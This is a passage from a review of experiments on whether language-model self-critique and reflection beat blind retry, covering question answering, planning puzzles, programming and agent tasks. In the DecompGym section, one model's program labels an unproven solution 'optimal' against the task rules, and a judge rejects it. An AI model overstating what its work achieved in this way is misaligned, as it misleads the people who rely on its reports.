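Matching by attempts gives every condition the same number of tries at the task. This suits settings where tries are limited, such as a live website where each one takes time or has consequences. However, it leaves out the computation that critiques use, which can be included by matching by tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The choice can reverse a conclusion. In the example with p = 0.4, the agent with critiques solves 92.5% of the tasks in four attempts. Blind retry needs five attempts to reach 92.2%, so the three critiques together help about as much as one extra attempt. If each critique uses as many tokens as an attempt, the same token budget allows seven blind attempts, which solve 97%. For critiques to match or beat blind retry on the same budget, each can use at most slightly more than a third of the tokens in an attempt. That is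 plausible for an agent that takes dozens of actions and then writes a paragraph, but the model also has to read the whole trajectory first, and for a short program the critique may be longer than the program.

Olausson and colleagues matched methods by number of samples and by number of generated tokens. Their main comparison counts each first program and each repair as one sample. This leaves out the text of the critiques, so they repeated the comparison using pass@t, which measures the share of problems solved against the number of tokens the model generated. Counting only generated tokens still favours methods with long prompts. İşcan's conditions all produced four programs, but the average prompt had 406 characters for blind retry and 1,483 for the program with its failed tests.

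A test can also give the control the model calls that the critic would have used. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) did this for a system that writes control programs for simulated machines, such as a lunar lander. The critic looks at images of how a program behaved and writes a diagnosis, which another call to the same model uses to write a better program. The control had no critic and used the saved calls to try more programs. The critic used about 40% of the calls, so in one set of 50-call runs the full system tried an average of 27 programs and the control 48. With 100 calls, the full system still reached its target sooner on all three problems, after a median of 13, 20 and 24 calls, compared with 28, 46 and 43 for the control.

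This is good evidence that the critic was worth the resources it used, but weaker evidence that its written diagnosis helped. In the control, no call received the images and the model had only the program's numerical scores, so part of the gain may come from access to the images. A further condition that shows the images directly to the model writing the program would separate their effect from that of the diagnosis.

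### Starting from the same first attempts

If each condition draws its own first attempts, one may start ahead by luck. Bai and colleagues avoid this by running the first attempt at each task once and sharing it among all conditions. The task ends there if the attempt succeeds; otherwise, each condition gets the same failed trajectory, a freshly reset environment and the same number of remaining attempts. Olausson and colleagues similarly draw their repairs from a fixed set of first programs.

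Sharing also makes small differences easier to detect, because the analysis can compare the conditions task by task. Only tasks that one condition solves and the other fails help show which is better. In the HotpotQA runs of Bai and colleagues, the agent that always read its critiques ended at 49% and the blind one at 50%. If the scores are treated as coming from two separate groups of 100 questions, the standard error of their difference is about 7 points. But the agent with critiques solved only two questions that the blind agent missed, and the blind agent solved three that the agent with critiques missed. With only five disagreements, the task-by-task comparison has a standard error of about 2 points.

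Even a careful design needs many tasks when the effect is small. An experimenter would need about 450 tasks with shared first attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5.5-point effect in the earlier example. The main experiments in *Reflexion* used between 40 and a few hundred tasks.

### Reflexion's experiment with tests and critiques

Shinn and colleagues ran an early version of such a test on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. They switched the agent's self-written tests and its critiques on and off separately.

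| | No critique | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

Critiques alone lowered the score by 8 points, tests alone left it unchanged, and the two together raised it by 8. Taken at face value, these results mean that the agent needs tests to detect and locate failures, and critiques to work out how to repair them. Shinn and colleagues conclude that debugging by trial and error without critiques is ineffective on hard programming tasks.

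Fifty problems are too few to support that conclusion. Each 8-point gap is four problems, and its standard error is about 10 points if the runs are treated as separate groups. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise, but the paper reports only totals. Even in the most favourable case, where the better condition solved four extra problems and lost none, four fair coin tosses would all land the same way one time in eight. The apparent interaction between tests and critiques, which is the difference between an 8-point gain with tests and an 8-point loss without them, is 16 points with a standard error of about 14.

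The condition with critiques but no tests also changes two things, because removing the tests takes away both the error messages and the signal to stop. As Shinn and colleagues explain, this agent could not finish early and had to keep editing programs that were already correct. In the revision formula, it rejected every answer, so its 52% is the success rate of its revisions. The critiques may have been poor, or they may have been reasonable advice about programs that needed no change. An agent that uses the tests only to decide when to stop, and writes its critiques without seeing the test output, would help distinguish these possibilities.

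There was no blind retry either, since the baseline had a single attempt. For these Rust problems, Shinn and colleagues report that 13% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong and 37% of those that failed were right. First drafts were right 60% of the time, so if those rates hold for them, about 54% failed the tests. By a rough estimate, replacing each failed draft once with a fresh one, also right 60% of the time, would bring the score to about 72%, above the full system's 68%. This estimate is too high because the failed drafts tend to come from harder problems, where a fresh attempt succeeds less often. But a blind retry that used the same tests could plausibly have matched the full system without any critique.

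## Results on question answering and planning puzzles

Question answering and planning puzzles allow cleaner tests than the Rust experiment, because a program can check a finished answer almost instantly. Researchers can give the same model a perfect verdict on its answer, its own verdict or no verdict, and compare the scores.

### With and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues ran the same critique loop under two stopping rules. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA, which the model answered without access to Wikipedia. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, a program with the answer key stopped the loop as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

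| | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose when self-critique used the answer key and fell when it did not. Some of the drops are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA, so its drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5 lost far more on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it to switch answers. They also tried three wordings of that request with GPT-4 Turbo, and none beat its first answers.

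The gains with the answer key don't show that the critiques were good either. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If a model is told its answer is wrong and guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried, it has a 50% chance of finding the right one within two retries. Guessing this way would raise the score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

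Guessing is harder on HotpotQA, where the answer is free text. GPT-4 still gained ten points there, but with no blind retry for comparison, it is unclear how many came from the critique. Shinn and colleagues ran a more informative test, comparing two versions of their agent that stored different content. Both had the relevant Wikipedia passages, the verdict and the last attempt, and one also had its critique. The critique added eight points, which therefore came from something beyond the verdict and the old attempt, although with 100 questions this is a net difference of only eight answers. In a later test by Bai and colleagues, critiques did no better than blind retry.

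Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 critique one another's solutions to GSM8K problems in a debate. With nine responses per problem, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, lower than the 88.2% from a majority vote over nine independent answers.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined the sentence-writing task on which Self-Refine had done well. Its first prompt did not clearly state that the model had to use every concept on the list, whereas the feedback prompt included a question about which ones were missing. With those prompts, critique raised the share of concepts that GPT-3.5 covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% before critique and 75.1% after it.

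### Four puzzles with a perfect checker

Kaya Stechly and colleagues, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, made the most detailed comparison of this period. They used a sound verifier, a program that accepts only correct solutions and rejects only incorrect ones, and tested GPT-4 on 100 instances each of Blocksworld and three other puzzles:

- Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers into 24.
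- Graph colouring asks for a colour for every point in a network, so that no two connected points match.
- Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but disguises the words, so that "put down" becomes "succumb".

Each critique loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and every new prompt included all earlier attempts and their feedback. In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 judged and criticised its own solutions. In the next three conditions, the verifier reported only pass or fail, the first error, or all errors, respectively. Blind retry ended when the verifier accepted a solution. The final condition sampled 15 answers and submitted the most common one without using a verifier.

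| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Verifier, pass/fail | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Verifier, all errors | not run | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Blind retry, 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Blind retry, 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
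| Majority vote, 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

The graph colouring results support the strong claim that critiques contribute nothing. With self-critique, GPT-4 lost most of the correct solutions it had found on its first attempt. Any form of verifier feedback more than doubled the score, but so did 15 blind attempts. The verifier mattered because it could identify a correct answer, and a majority vote over 15 answers without a verifier brought no improvement. Blind retry also used fewer tokens, since its prompt did not grow with each round.

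Stechly and colleagues write that the amount of feedback made very little difference, which holds for the other puzzles but not for Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 solved 87 puzzles when the verifier identified the first error, compared with 60 with pass/fail feedback and 72 with 25 blind attempts. The 27-puzzle gap between first-error and pass/fail feedback is more than four times its standard error.

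One plausible explanation is that the message identifies the first move the hand cannot make and the condition it violates, so the model can keep the earlier moves and change the rest. In a graph, by contrast, recolouring one point may create a clash somewhere else. The benefit also seems to depend on familiar words, because the same kind of message didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld. The useful text in these runs came from a program that checks plans. GPT-4's own critiques of Blocksworld plans were often wrong about whether a move's conditions were met.

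Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4's verdicts separately, on 4,100 proposed solutions for Game of 24 and 500 for each of the other puzzles.

| | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every answer, so it rarely kept a correct first answer and the loop usually ran to the round limit. By then the prompt contained a long list of false criticisms, some about connections that did not exist in the graph.

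The verdicts were much better on Blocksworld, where self-critique raised the score by 15 points. The remaining weakness was false acceptance, the risk of which grows with each round. If GPT-4 accepts a wrong plan 18.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.814⁵) of accepting at least one of five wrong plans.

Verdict errors alone do not explain the Game of 24 results. At the measured error rates, the revision formula predicts a gain if revisions are as good as first attempts, but the loop solved three puzzles while a single attempt solved five. Either the verdicts were worse inside the loop, or the critiques made later attempts worse. GPT-4's verdicts were also sometimes inconsistent with its own arithmetic. In a test on expressions that equal 24, it calculated 81.6% of them correctly but marked only 79.1% as right.

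### Simulating the puzzle in writing

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) presented new evidence for self-critique on Blocksworld in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They tested an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. The model solved 49.8% with a single plan and 85.5% after criticising its own plans without an outside verifier. Taking a majority vote over five critiques of each plan raised the score to 89.3%. The same loop with a sound verifier reached 91.5%.

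The critique prompt lists every action with its preconditions (the facts that must hold before the action) and its effects (the facts that change afterwards). For each move in the plan, the model must look up the preconditions, check them against the current arrangement and write out the new arrangement. It must then conclude that the plan is correct, is wrong or doesn't reach the goal. If the plan fails, the next planning prompt includes both the plan and the critique. The loop runs for up to ten rounds.

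One example starts with blocks 4, 1, 2 and 5 stacked from the bottom up, and block 3 on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 5, block 3 on block 2, and block 1 still on block 4. In its first plan, the model put block 3 on block 2 and later tried to pick up block 2. The critique went through the moves and correctly found that block 2 was no longer free. The second plan made a similar mistake. The third reached the goal in six moves, but then tried to pick up block 1 from the table, although it was on block 4. After the critique pointed this out, the model lifted block 1 off block 4 and put it back, which was unnecessary but legal, and the plan passed.

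Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another to find out which ones mattered. These runs used 1,000 puzzles with three to seven blocks.

| Critique prompt | First plan | After up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step check, worked examples, five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% |
| The same with a single critique | 56.2% | 79.7% |
| Worked examples removed | 55.7% | 79.5% |
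| Rules removed as well | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-step check removed as well | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a general request to reason through the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The last prompt is close to what most earlier experiments used, and it achieved almost nothing. The loop still did fairly well without the written rules, perhaps because Blocksworld is so familiar that the model had already learned them. Performance fell more when the prompt no longer required the model to check and update the arrangement after every move.

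The change since GPT-4 is due partly to better prompts, not only to better models. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the older critique prompts from Stechly's group, with puzzles in ordinary English, the score rose only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With formal notation and a request to reason first, it rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained more than 20 points with the newer prompt, but the small open model Gemma 2 27B gained nothing on Blocksworld, so some capability is also necessary.

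The experiment does not show how the critiques helped, because no condition kept the verdicts but removed the text of the critiques. Some of the gain may come from repairs that the critiques suggested, but a model that recognises a correct plan could also solve many puzzles by writing new plans until one passes. Without voting, the loop made about six model calls per puzzle, compared with one for the baseline. The model very rarely rejected a correct plan, so it usually kept one once it had written it. In 2023, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati had found only a modest gain on Blocksworld, and Bohnet and colleagues recount that the model in that study passed many wrong plans.

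Accepting incorrect plans remained the most common error, and it lowered scores more on larger puzzles. With three to seven blocks, the test score was 79.5% with a single critique per plan and 92.7% with a sound verifier. On Mystery Blocksworld, the loop reached 37.8% with voting and 37.3% with a verifier, so scores there were limited by the model's ability to write a correct plan.

### Known rules and hidden facts

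Blocksworld suits self-critique because the prompt states the current arrangement of the blocks and the rules for how each action changes it. The model can therefore work out the result of each move in writing instead of observing it. Mistakes in this simulation are reasoning errors, which a better procedure or a vote over several critiques can reduce.

In ALFWorld, the agent lacks part of the state s, such as the position of the lamp. On an unfamiliar website, the agent may see the entire page but have no information about what a button does, so it lacks part of the transition function T. The model can still write a fluent simulation in either case, but it has to make up the missing part. Voting over five critiques helps little, because all five come from a model without the missing information.

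Later results on single questions partly fit this distinction. The logical formulas that Stav and colleagues used resemble Blocksworld in this respect, and the five models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one there. The worst model did so on 2.1% of the formulas. On the expert-knowledge questions, multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first. When it reviewed its answers, it changed about three quarters of those right answers to wrong ones but got enough others right to finish at 13.5%, which looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes.

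A second look can lower accuracy even when the prompt contains all the necessary information. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) compared first and second answers from 29 open models. The second answers were less accurate for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks models to infer causation from a list of correlations. The BoolQ prompt includes the passage, but rereading it offers no mechanical check like the one in Blocksworld. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request for a second answer with 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered the average score, though the neutral wording reduced it least.

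A model's score can rise even when self-critique turns many right answers wrong. In Zhang's data, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong answers on GSM8K and changed 44 right ones to wrong, which was 19% of those it had right at first. Its score rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The first score is far below what this model usually achieves on such problems, so a better first prompt might have produced much of the gain. Zhang notes that the models ran under different settings and that the records of some runs are incomplete.

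### Reflection against a plain second attempt

Most of these studies compare a model's second answer with its first. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) instead compared second answers produced in two ways. In one condition, the model received its first answer and could keep or revise it. In the other, it answered the question again from scratch. They ran each condition ten times with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

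In the MalAlgoQA task, a model sees a maths question and one of its answer options, which may be wrong, and chooses which of four explanations leads to that option. GPT-4o scored 79.2% when it reviewed its answer and 79.4% when it started again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with review, and the other three models showed no clear difference. On questions about the order of events, Claude gained 1.8 points from review, which is statistically significant, although the paper's text reports no significant gain. On a third task, guessing the star rating that goes with a film review, all five models' squared errors were 8% to 29% larger with review than with fresh answers. The prompt had asked the model to agree or disagree with its earlier rating. A more neutral prompt reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

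Human annotators improved on all three tasks. On MalAlgoQA, their average score rose from 83% to 88% when they reviewed their answers. They revised less often than the models, and a larger share of their revisions were improvements. But there was no matching condition in which people answered again from scratch, so some of their gain may come from spending more time on the question.

On MalAlgoQA, the models already revised wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, so they could detect some of their errors. To test repair separately, Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its first answer was correct. A random guess among the three remaining explanations would fix a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 37%, GPT-4o matched chance, and Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large fixed only 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers. For the weaker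 models, then, the signal helped mainly by preventing changes to right answers, as the answer key did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Tao and colleagues explain their results with information theory, arguing that a second look cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer because it brings in no outside information. This would be true of a reasoner that had already drawn every conclusion that follows from the prompt, but a language model hasn't. The solution to a Blocksworld puzzle follows entirely from its prompt, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro missed half of the solutions on the first pass and found most of them after more calculation. The argument applies best to missing facts and to judgements such as film ratings, where no calculation settles the answer.

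Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more open-ended task of writing four trick questions for a psychological test without copying from published tests. A well-known example gives the total price of a bat and a ball and the difference between their prices, and most people first guess the wrong price for the ball. Three judge models identified the items that failed. The tested model then replaced those items, either with no further guidance or after writing keywords, instructions or an explanation of the failure for itself.

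On average, the share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. The plain retry did about as well as the keywords and the instructions. Explanations did best overall, but their advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models. Failed replacements broke the same rule as before in 85% of cases, compared with about 75% expected by chance. In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads and wrongly wrote that it wasn't part of the published tests. On the next attempt, it repeated the riddle and the justification. The exact rates are uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with human raters, but there is little sign that the models' advice to themselves helped much more than a new attempt would have.

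### Correction within a single answer

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought, often question and revise their work before they submit anything. This may be one reason why newer models gain little from a separate critique afterward. In tests by Tao and colleagues, a second look lowered GPT-5.2's score on MalAlgoQA from 84.2% to 83.1%. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro improved by only one or two points on hard reasoning questions, and from 97% to 100% on the logical formulas.

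*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every place where the model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the passages between one such answer and the next confirmed the earlier answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

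Reasoning models may still correct themselves often, because the count starts at the first complete answer and leaves out any mistake the model corrected before that. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested that earlier stage in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let a model begin a solution, had another model insert an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and let the first model continue as if it had written the error itself.

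| GSM8K | Undisturbed | After an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, recovered best, but QwQ did so only when the opening was in its own style. When a different model had written the opening, QwQ's score fell to 24.0%, while R1 still reached 87.0%. Silver and colleagues caution that inserted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own errors, which it finds plausible.

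Natural errors do seem harder to escape. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that the first step of a reasoning model's solution strongly influences its final answer, especially on difficult problems, and calls the models' ability to correct themselves overstated. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that the main weakness of four smaller open models without such training was failing to notice errors while writing. The models did turn away from wrong paths when the researchers inserted expressions of doubt, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error's location was known.

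Training on solutions with more rechecking can still be useful. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on worked solutions that reached the right answer either once or six times, with the same total number of tokens. The solutions that reached it six times raised accuracy by about four points more than those that reached it once, and nearly all of that difference came from better first answers. For a model that has already learned to reason this way, the natural control for a critique round is a longer first answer with the same number of tokens, but none of these experiments included that control.

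## Results on programming and interactive tasks

A failed test shows that a program returned the wrong value, but not which line caused the error or how to fix it. A critique can supply that explanation, so programming tasks are useful for studying whether the explanation is worth generating. Longer interactive tasks give the agent more information, but the cause of a failure is often harder to find in it.

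### Repairing a program or writing a new one

In the main early comparison, from 2023, Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, which ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems. The interpreter ran each program on the same tests that decided the final score. After a failure, the model received either the error message or an input that gave a wrong output, along with the expected output. It then wrote an explanation and a repaired program. The baseline generated the same number of programs, each from scratch.

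GPT-4's success rate on APPS depended on how it divided its attempts between first programs and repairs. With ten first programs and one repair of each, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. The best division beat fresh attempts by about 8%. GPT-3.5 barely gained on APPS overall, although its success rate on the competition problems was up to 34% higher than with fresh attempts. More first programs helped every model, but more repairs of the same program usually weren't worth the extra attempts. Olausson and colleagues explain that a larger set of first programs is more likely to contain one that is nearly right.

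Sixteen human programmers explained 40 of GPT-4's failed programs to test the suspicion that poor explanations were limiting the repairs. Each program received two human explanations and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The table gives the share of repairs that passed the tests.

| Problems | GPT-4's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
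| Interview level | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The failed programs and tests were the same for GPT-4 and the human programmers, so the difference must come from the explanations. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The programmers also proposed large changes somewhat more often and expressed uncertainty in seven cases, which GPT-4 never did. Explanations from a stronger model also helped. GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's explanations than with its own or with fresh attempts at every budget.

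The quality of a critique therefore matters even when the tests stay fixed. But the expert programmers had skill that GPT-4 lacked, and the experiment compared their explanations with GPT-4's. It did not compare repair with fresh attempts. The experiment shows how much a good critique could add, and GPT-4's critiques added much less.

More recent work supports the point about varied starting points. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, used 400 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and asks for the result of applying it to a new grid. In their first system, several agents describe the pattern in words, then another agent turns the descriptions into a Python function and runs it on the example pairs. If the function fails, the agent sees the expected and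 actual grids and revises the function.

This feedback is exact, yet removing the revisions lowered the score only from 57.5% to 56.75%, a difference of three puzzles. A second system, which could respond to a failure by sending out new agents to look for a different pattern, solved 67.25%. Moghe and Chin argue that many failed functions rest on a wrong idea about the pattern, so correcting details cannot fix them.

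The new agents in the second system read a summary of the failure, so they aren't retrying blindly. The second system cost $0.62 per puzzle, compared with $0.25 for the first, and some of its gain may come from the larger budget. However, generating more programs with the first system brought diminishing returns, which suggests that its main limit was a lack of new ideas.

### DecompGym with and without reflection

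The most informative recent programming test is DecompGym, which Cheng and colleagues released in October 2026. In each task, a coding agent writes a program for an optimisation problem, such as cutting ordered widths of paper from as few rolls as possible. The program must follow a prescribed method that splits the problem into a master problem and smaller subproblems and passes information between them. Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attempted all 81 instances, which come from nine families of problems.

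A program succeeds if it runs within 60 seconds and its solution obeys the problem's constraints and has a value within 1% of the best possible. GPT-6 Astra must also judge, from reading the code, that the program follows the prescribed method.

Of the 972 first attempts, 853 succeeded. Each of the 119 failures was then retried under two policies. Under regeneration, the model wrote a new program from the original task, as in blind retry. Under reflection, the same model first read the failed program, its output and the judge's written reasons, and wrote advice. It then made the next attempt with that advice and the old program as input.

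A single retry solved 94 of the 119 failures with reflection and 67 with regeneration. The models differed widely, as these counts from the published scores show:

| Model | Failed first attempts | Solved by regeneration | Solved by reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
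| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Four other models | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for 17 of the 27 extra successes, mostly because of one recurring mistake. On one paper-cutting task, its first program used 87 rolls, the true minimum, and labelled the solution optimal. The prescribed method builds up a collection of cutting patterns and then picks the best combination. The program had shown only that no better combination existed among the patterns it had generated, and another pattern might have allowed one. The task instructions forbid the label "optimal" without a proof that covers all patterns.

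The judge rejected the program and quoted the line of code that set the label. In its advice, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated this diagnosis and noted that the program never compared its solution with a lower bound. The second program again used 87 rolls but applied the label only if a lower bound confirmed it, and the judge accepted this program. Under regeneration, the model made the same mistake in all ten attempts.

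Blind retry does little to fix an error that the model makes nearly every time, even when the original instructions warn against it. After the judge rejected a program's method, the next attempt passed all three checks in 41 of 44 cases with reflection and 38 of 101 with regeneration.

Reflection did much worse when a solution was valid but not good enough. The feedback then indicated only that the value missed the target, not what the target was or how large the gap was. The next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 such cases. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were of this kind, and after three attempts it had solved 75 instances with reflection and 76 with regeneration.

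Feedback may not explain all of this contrast, because the two kinds of failure also differ in difficulty. Changing one condition can be enough to correct a label, whereas improving a poor solution may require a different algorithm. Many of the poor solutions came from a single family, transport problems with a fixed charge for each route used, which was also the hardest family on the first attempt. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving the agent the bounds its program had reached when it stopped. Testing this on the same failures would show how much of the difficulty comes from missing information.

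Reflection's lead over regeneration is also smaller when counted in other ways. If the benchmark had accepted unproven claims of optimality, it would have been 8 instances after one retry instead of 27. After ten attempts under the original rules, reflection had solved 117 of the 119 failures and regeneration had solved 110. Reflection used more tokens for nine of the eleven models with comparable counts. For Claude Sonnet 5 the increase was about 27%, but its total working time fell because it needed fewer attempts. Each policy ran only once per model and instance, so the small differences for the other models may be noise.

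Reflection drew on both the old program and the judge's reasons, and the design cannot separate the effect of the old program from that of the advice. In the paper-cutting example, the advice added little to the judge's reasons, and an agent given those reasons directly might have done just as well. The judge was also one of the two strongest models in the study, so its comments are more like the explanations from stronger models in the earlier experiment than like self-critique.

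GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every instance on the first attempt. Four newer Anthropic models solved every instance they had first failed after regenerating the program once. These tasks are therefore no longer useful for testing reflection in the strongest agents, which requires problems they still fail.

### Reflection during longer tasks

In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, Tan, Tsang and Qian tested whether an agent can use what it learned in one round of experiments to plan the next. They used a simulated search for new materials from the benchmark *MADE* (2026), in which an agent has a limited number of queries to find new stable compounds. The agent receives the formation energy of each compound it proposes (the energy change when the compound forms from its elements) and uses these values to guide its search.

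Tan and colleagues ran a ReAct agent on 30 chemical systems for eight episodes each. Giving the agent its reflections from earlier episodes increased the number of new stable materials it found per episode by 4.6 with Qwen3-30B and by 6.5 with Qwen3.5-122B. The number of discoveries also tended to rise from one episode to the next, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence that the agent was learning from its memory and not just succeeding by chance.

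Luck would not produce a steady rise, but the agent might also improve steadily with only a list of its earlier proposals and their energies. Testing a control agent that has this list but writes no critique would show how much the reflections contribute. The information in the reflections came from the environment, since the agent cannot know a compound's energy before querying the environment.

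Reflection also led the agent to concentrate its queries on families of compounds near the threshold of stability and cover fewer compositions. This works well if most of the stable materials lie in those families. Tan and colleagues warn that this narrower search could make the agent settle too early where stable materials are rarer, but they did not test that case directly.

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, by Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, measured how much experimental results help an agent make discoveries in biology. It used data from Cell Painting, a method that stains and photographs cells to show how a treatment changes them. One agent revised its hypotheses after each round of results, while the baseline relied only on what the model had learned in training. Over 800 replicated experiments, access to the results raised discoveries by 53.4%. This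 is strong evidence that an agent can use feedback from experiments, but the comparison does not show whether a separate written critique would improve the results further.

Reflection did not help a GPT-4.1 agent on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files (OPPO AI Agent Team, *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, 2025). At every step, another model summarized and commented on the steps so far, and the agent read this before it continued. The agent scored 55.15% with these reflections and 55.76% without them, a difference of one question.

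The team also tried having the agent reflect only after steps that a model had scored poorly. Reflecting after only the worst steps gave 56.36%, one question more than the plain agent, while two looser thresholds lowered the score by four and six questions. The paper concludes that reflection helps an agent if it comes at the right moment. However, with 165 questions, the standard error of a single score is about six questions, so none of these differences supports a firm conclusion. Neither do the differences by difficulty, where the agent with reflection answered three more questions correctly at the easiest level, six fewer at the middle level and two more at the hardest.

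Extra attempts did better. When the agent answered each question four times and a model picked the best answer, the score rose to 63.03%, which is 12 more correct answers than with a single attempt. This took roughly four times as much computation but didn't require the answer key or a critique.

The weakest results came from reflections that the model wrote in the middle of its answer. In *ReFlect*, Fan Huang (2026) ran a pilot study with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B on six kinds of tasks, from olympiad mathematics to household planning. Every three steps, the model had to stop and go through a checklist covering its current state, contradictions, assumptions, direction and next decision. This version never had the best score outright on any task, though it sometimes tied for it, and on household planning it beat a ReAct agent on some measures.

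Huang read 100 of Qwen's reflections and classed 90 as boilerplate, nearly identical statements that there were no contradictions and the work was on track. Reflection changed Qwen's answer in one of 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and never changed Llama's. Llama's result is weak evidence about the value of critiques, because 85% of its runs contained no proper reflection. Qwen got stuck repeating the same check until it reached the length limit in 7% of its runs, and Llama did so in 23%.

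The pilot used older models and only ten problems per task and model. Its prompt, Huang's checklist, was also undemanding. The model had to check for contradictions but, unlike with the successful Blocksworld prompt of Bohnet and colleagues, did not have to recompute anything.

A further comparison in *ReFlect*, on 300 problems, appears to favour environment feedback. Averaged over the two models, Reflexion scored 19.2% with three attempts and environment feedback, compared with 13.4% for Self-Refine and 15.0% for a single attempt. But under a different scoring procedure that Huang used elsewhere in the paper, the gap between Reflexion and Self-Refine was only 0.7 points. The comparison also didn't include a blind retry, so even the larger gap might come from the extra attempts.

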